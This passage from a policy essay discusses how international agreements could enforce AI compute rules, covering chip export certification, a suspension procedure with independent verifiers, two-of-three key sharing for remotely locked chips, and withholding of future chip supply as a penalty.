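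Trager and colleagues note that certification would probably be necessary for buying AI technology but not sufficient, because exporting states already consider other factors. A provider could refuse a certified country over a trade dispute even if the country's certificate remained valid. Other providers might then refuse too, because export-control groups often discourage members from making a sale that another member has turned down. To protect recipients, the agreement would need to limit that practice to refusals based on a lost certificate.

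Belfield proposes a similar condition for chips alone. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, participating states would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country unless it complied with an International AI Agency's safeguards. He borrows the idea from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes nuclear exports depend on IAEA safeguards. The agreement would need a handful of participants, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies control the supply chain.

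Belfield is less clear about who would decide. The agency would write the safeguards and "help monitor compliance", but if an excluded country improved, the participating states "can reassess". Presumably they could also refuse to reassess, even if the agency's inspectors were satisfied. He thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China. The inspectors would then come from an organisation run by the chip suppliers and their allies, so an excluded country would have reason to doubt their neutrality.

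He accepts that large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent such a system, as many states resent the nuclear treaty's division between those that may have weapons and those that may not. He replies that American export controls already deny some countries access, whereas his agreement would at least set out how they could regain it. That is a real improvement for a country that wants chips, though it would be a larger one if the agency's finding bound the exporters.

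### Doubtful evidence and short suspensions

Inspectors will often find something suspicious without being able to prove a breach. Baker and colleagues list steps that a verifier could take, from mild to severe:

1. Ask the state for clarification.
2. Investigate the suspicious site, company or employees more closely.
3. Use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows, up to reading the developer's code.
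4. In extreme cases, demand that some or all of the state's AI clusters be switched off during the investigation.
5. Have the enforcing parties apply part of a penalty, or apply it with some probability.

The last step is meant for a state that tries to hide one large violation in many small, doubtful ones. Suppose five separate incidents each have a 25% chance of being a real violation. A neutral decider using the earlier 30% threshold would excuse all five if it judged each one separately. Yet if the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 44% after two and 76% after five. The decider should therefore look at the whole record and check for a common cause, because one faulty electricity meter could produce all five incidents.

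Partial penalties are harder to defend when the evidence stays weak, since an innocent state with poor equipment could lose a little access every few months. A temporary suspension has the advantage that someone must examine the evidence before it can continue. None of the four proposals sets out such a procedure for AI benefits, although the Director-General's 30-day power in the MIRI draft comes close. An agreement could adapt it as follows:

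1. The provider may suspend access at once. Within 24 hours it gives its reasons to the recipient and its evidence to an independent verifier.
2. The recipient admits inspectors within another 24 hours, the same time that the MIRI draft allows for a challenge inspection.
3. The verifier publishes its finding by day 14.
4. A panel, or a vote of members without the provider and the recipient, decides by day 30 whether to prolong the suspension.
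5. If it does not, access resumes automatically.

The provider could still act quickly, which is the best argument for letting it decide, but deadlock would restore the benefit instead of ending it. The agreement could exempt services such as hospitals unless they were part of the danger. It should also forbid a second suspension on the same evidence and limit the total number of days suspended. Otherwise a provider could impose six 30-day suspensions in a year and cut off the recipient's access for almost half the year.

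The US cut-off of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit alone would not have shortened it. But under the proposed procedure, foreign users would have learned the reasons on the first day and seen an outside finding by the fourteenth. The procedure would not help much if the provider refused to reveal its intelligence even to the verifier. The suspension should then lapse, or the provider should pay to continue it, similar to the compensation the United States has suggested for security measures in trade.

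A suspension would not reach chips already delivered unless they had some form of remote lock.

### How a two-of-three key rule would work

A remote lock would let a provider disable chips after delivery. Belfield describes chips with a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed, digitally signed licence. Without it, the chip slows down or stops. If the provider alone signed the licences, it could disable a foreign data centre as easily as it can close an online account. An agreement could instead require signatures from any two of three parties: the provider, the recipient and an independent verifier.

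Cryptographers can split a key so that one holder learns nothing useful from its own part. A simple method uses a straight line. If the secret is 7, the line could be y = 7 + 3x. One party receives the point (1, 10), another (2, 13) and the third (3, 16). Any two parties can draw the line through their points and find the secret where it crosses the vertical axis. One party alone can't work out the secret, because lines through its point can cross the axis at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and can produce a joint signature without assembling the whole key. Designers could also give each party a separate key and have the chip check for two valid signatures.

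The verifier in effect decides whenever the provider and the recipient disagree. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days. If the provider refuses to renew because of a tariff dispute, the recipient and the verifier can sign together to keep the chips running. If the verifier finds a secret training run and the provider agrees, the recipient's signature is not enough and the chips stop.

The rule is weak when the provider and recipient agree, because a provider that does not want to lose a good customer could sign with the recipient and overrule the verifier. President Carter's wish to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel shows that providers can be too lenient. Giving the third key to a rival supplier would make such collusion harder, but the rival would then have the casting vote.

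Belfield also describes training runs that start only after every party has approved them, which he calls "akin to distributing a veto". Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China each permanently disable the other's clusters, and licences that several countries must renew, but they left both out of the treaty text. These arrangements are better at stopping violations, but they also let a single hostile party stop a party that has done nothing wrong.

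A rough calculation shows the difference. Assume that the recipient always signs, while the provider and the verifier each wrongly refuse 20% of innocent recipients and rightly refuse 90% of guilty ones. If their judgements are independent, the two rules work out as follows:

| Rule | Innocent recipients that lose their chips | Guilty recipients that lose their chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of the three can keep the chips running | 4% | 81% |
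| Any one of the three can stop them | 36% | 99% |

With the earlier invented figures of 30 for a wrongful withdrawal and 70 for a missed violation, the two-of-three rule does less expected damage if the probability of a violation is below about 43%. The real difference would be smaller because the provider and the verifier would see much of the same evidence and make some of the same mistakes.

Designers must also decide whether chips keep running when they receive no message. With renewable licences, chips stop unless the licence is renewed, so a failure at the verifier's office could leave a hospital dependent on the provider. Alternatively, chips could run until they receive a shut-off order signed by two parties. This is safer for the hospital, but a cheating recipient could disconnect its data centre from the internet and never receive the order. Licences that last several months would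 be a compromise, but they would make shut-off slower.

### Locks that do not yet exist

The mathematics of shared keys is well established, but locks on chips have not been proven against a determined government, which would have the chips in its possession and could spend years trying to break them. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that secure controls on chips would take two to five years to develop, although weaker versions might be ready within months. They saw no significant progress in the year after that estimate. Once the controls were developed, factories would need time to produce the new chips, and adding controls to old ones might take another year or two.

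Baker and colleagues likewise expect that states could get around controls on or attached to chips until researchers make substantial progress. They also worry about untrusted suppliers. A recipient would have to check that an American chip contained no hidden switch outside the shared system, or the two-of-three rule would be worthless. In July 2026 Finke's working assumption was still that no such keys existed. Without them, he argues, a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

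Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action when a device can be used both to inspect and to punish. This is sensible even if the locks are weak, because an attacker who stole a single master key could otherwise disable a country's data centres. But governments should not yet base an agreement on being able to switch off chips after delivery.

### What a provider could still withhold

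Even perfect locks would protect only what the recipient already has, since a provider could still refuse to supply new chips or spare parts. Keys would be even less useful for access to a model on the provider's own servers, because the provider could ignore the signatures and reject the recipient's requests. To prevent that, the provider would have to place an encrypted copy of the model on locked chips in a third country. The copy would still become outdated if the provider stopped updating it.

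Belfield argues that withholding new chips is a powerful penalty because old ones become outdated within years or even months. If comparable countries doubled their computing power every year, a recipient cut off from new chips would have half as much as they did after one year and a quarter after two. Its hospitals could keep using existing models. Stopping deliveries is therefore a suitable penalty for breaking a training limit, since it mainly affects what the recipient can build next. It would do little to stop a violation already under way, and a provider could just as easily use it to seek lower tariffs.

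A treaty could make that kind of pressure more expensive for the provider. The provider might deliver chips ahead of schedule, or deposit money with a neutral third party that would pay the recipient after an unjustified cut-off. In the earlier illustration of threats, a deposit of more than 20 would raise the provider's cost for each cut-off from 20 to over 40, and the provider would no longer gain from the threat even if no other customers left. The deposit would also require a neutral judge to decide whether a cut-off was unjustified.

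Both sides could also begin with small, reversible steps. A recipient might pause its most advanced training for six months in return for one delivery of chips, and extend the pause only if the next delivery arrived. That would let the provider build a record of keeping its word before either side risked much. But a provider that had gained an overwhelming lead in AI might no longer care about a deposit or its reputation. A recipient that feared this would have reason to pause its AI programme rather than dismantle it, so that it could restart if the provider broke the deal.
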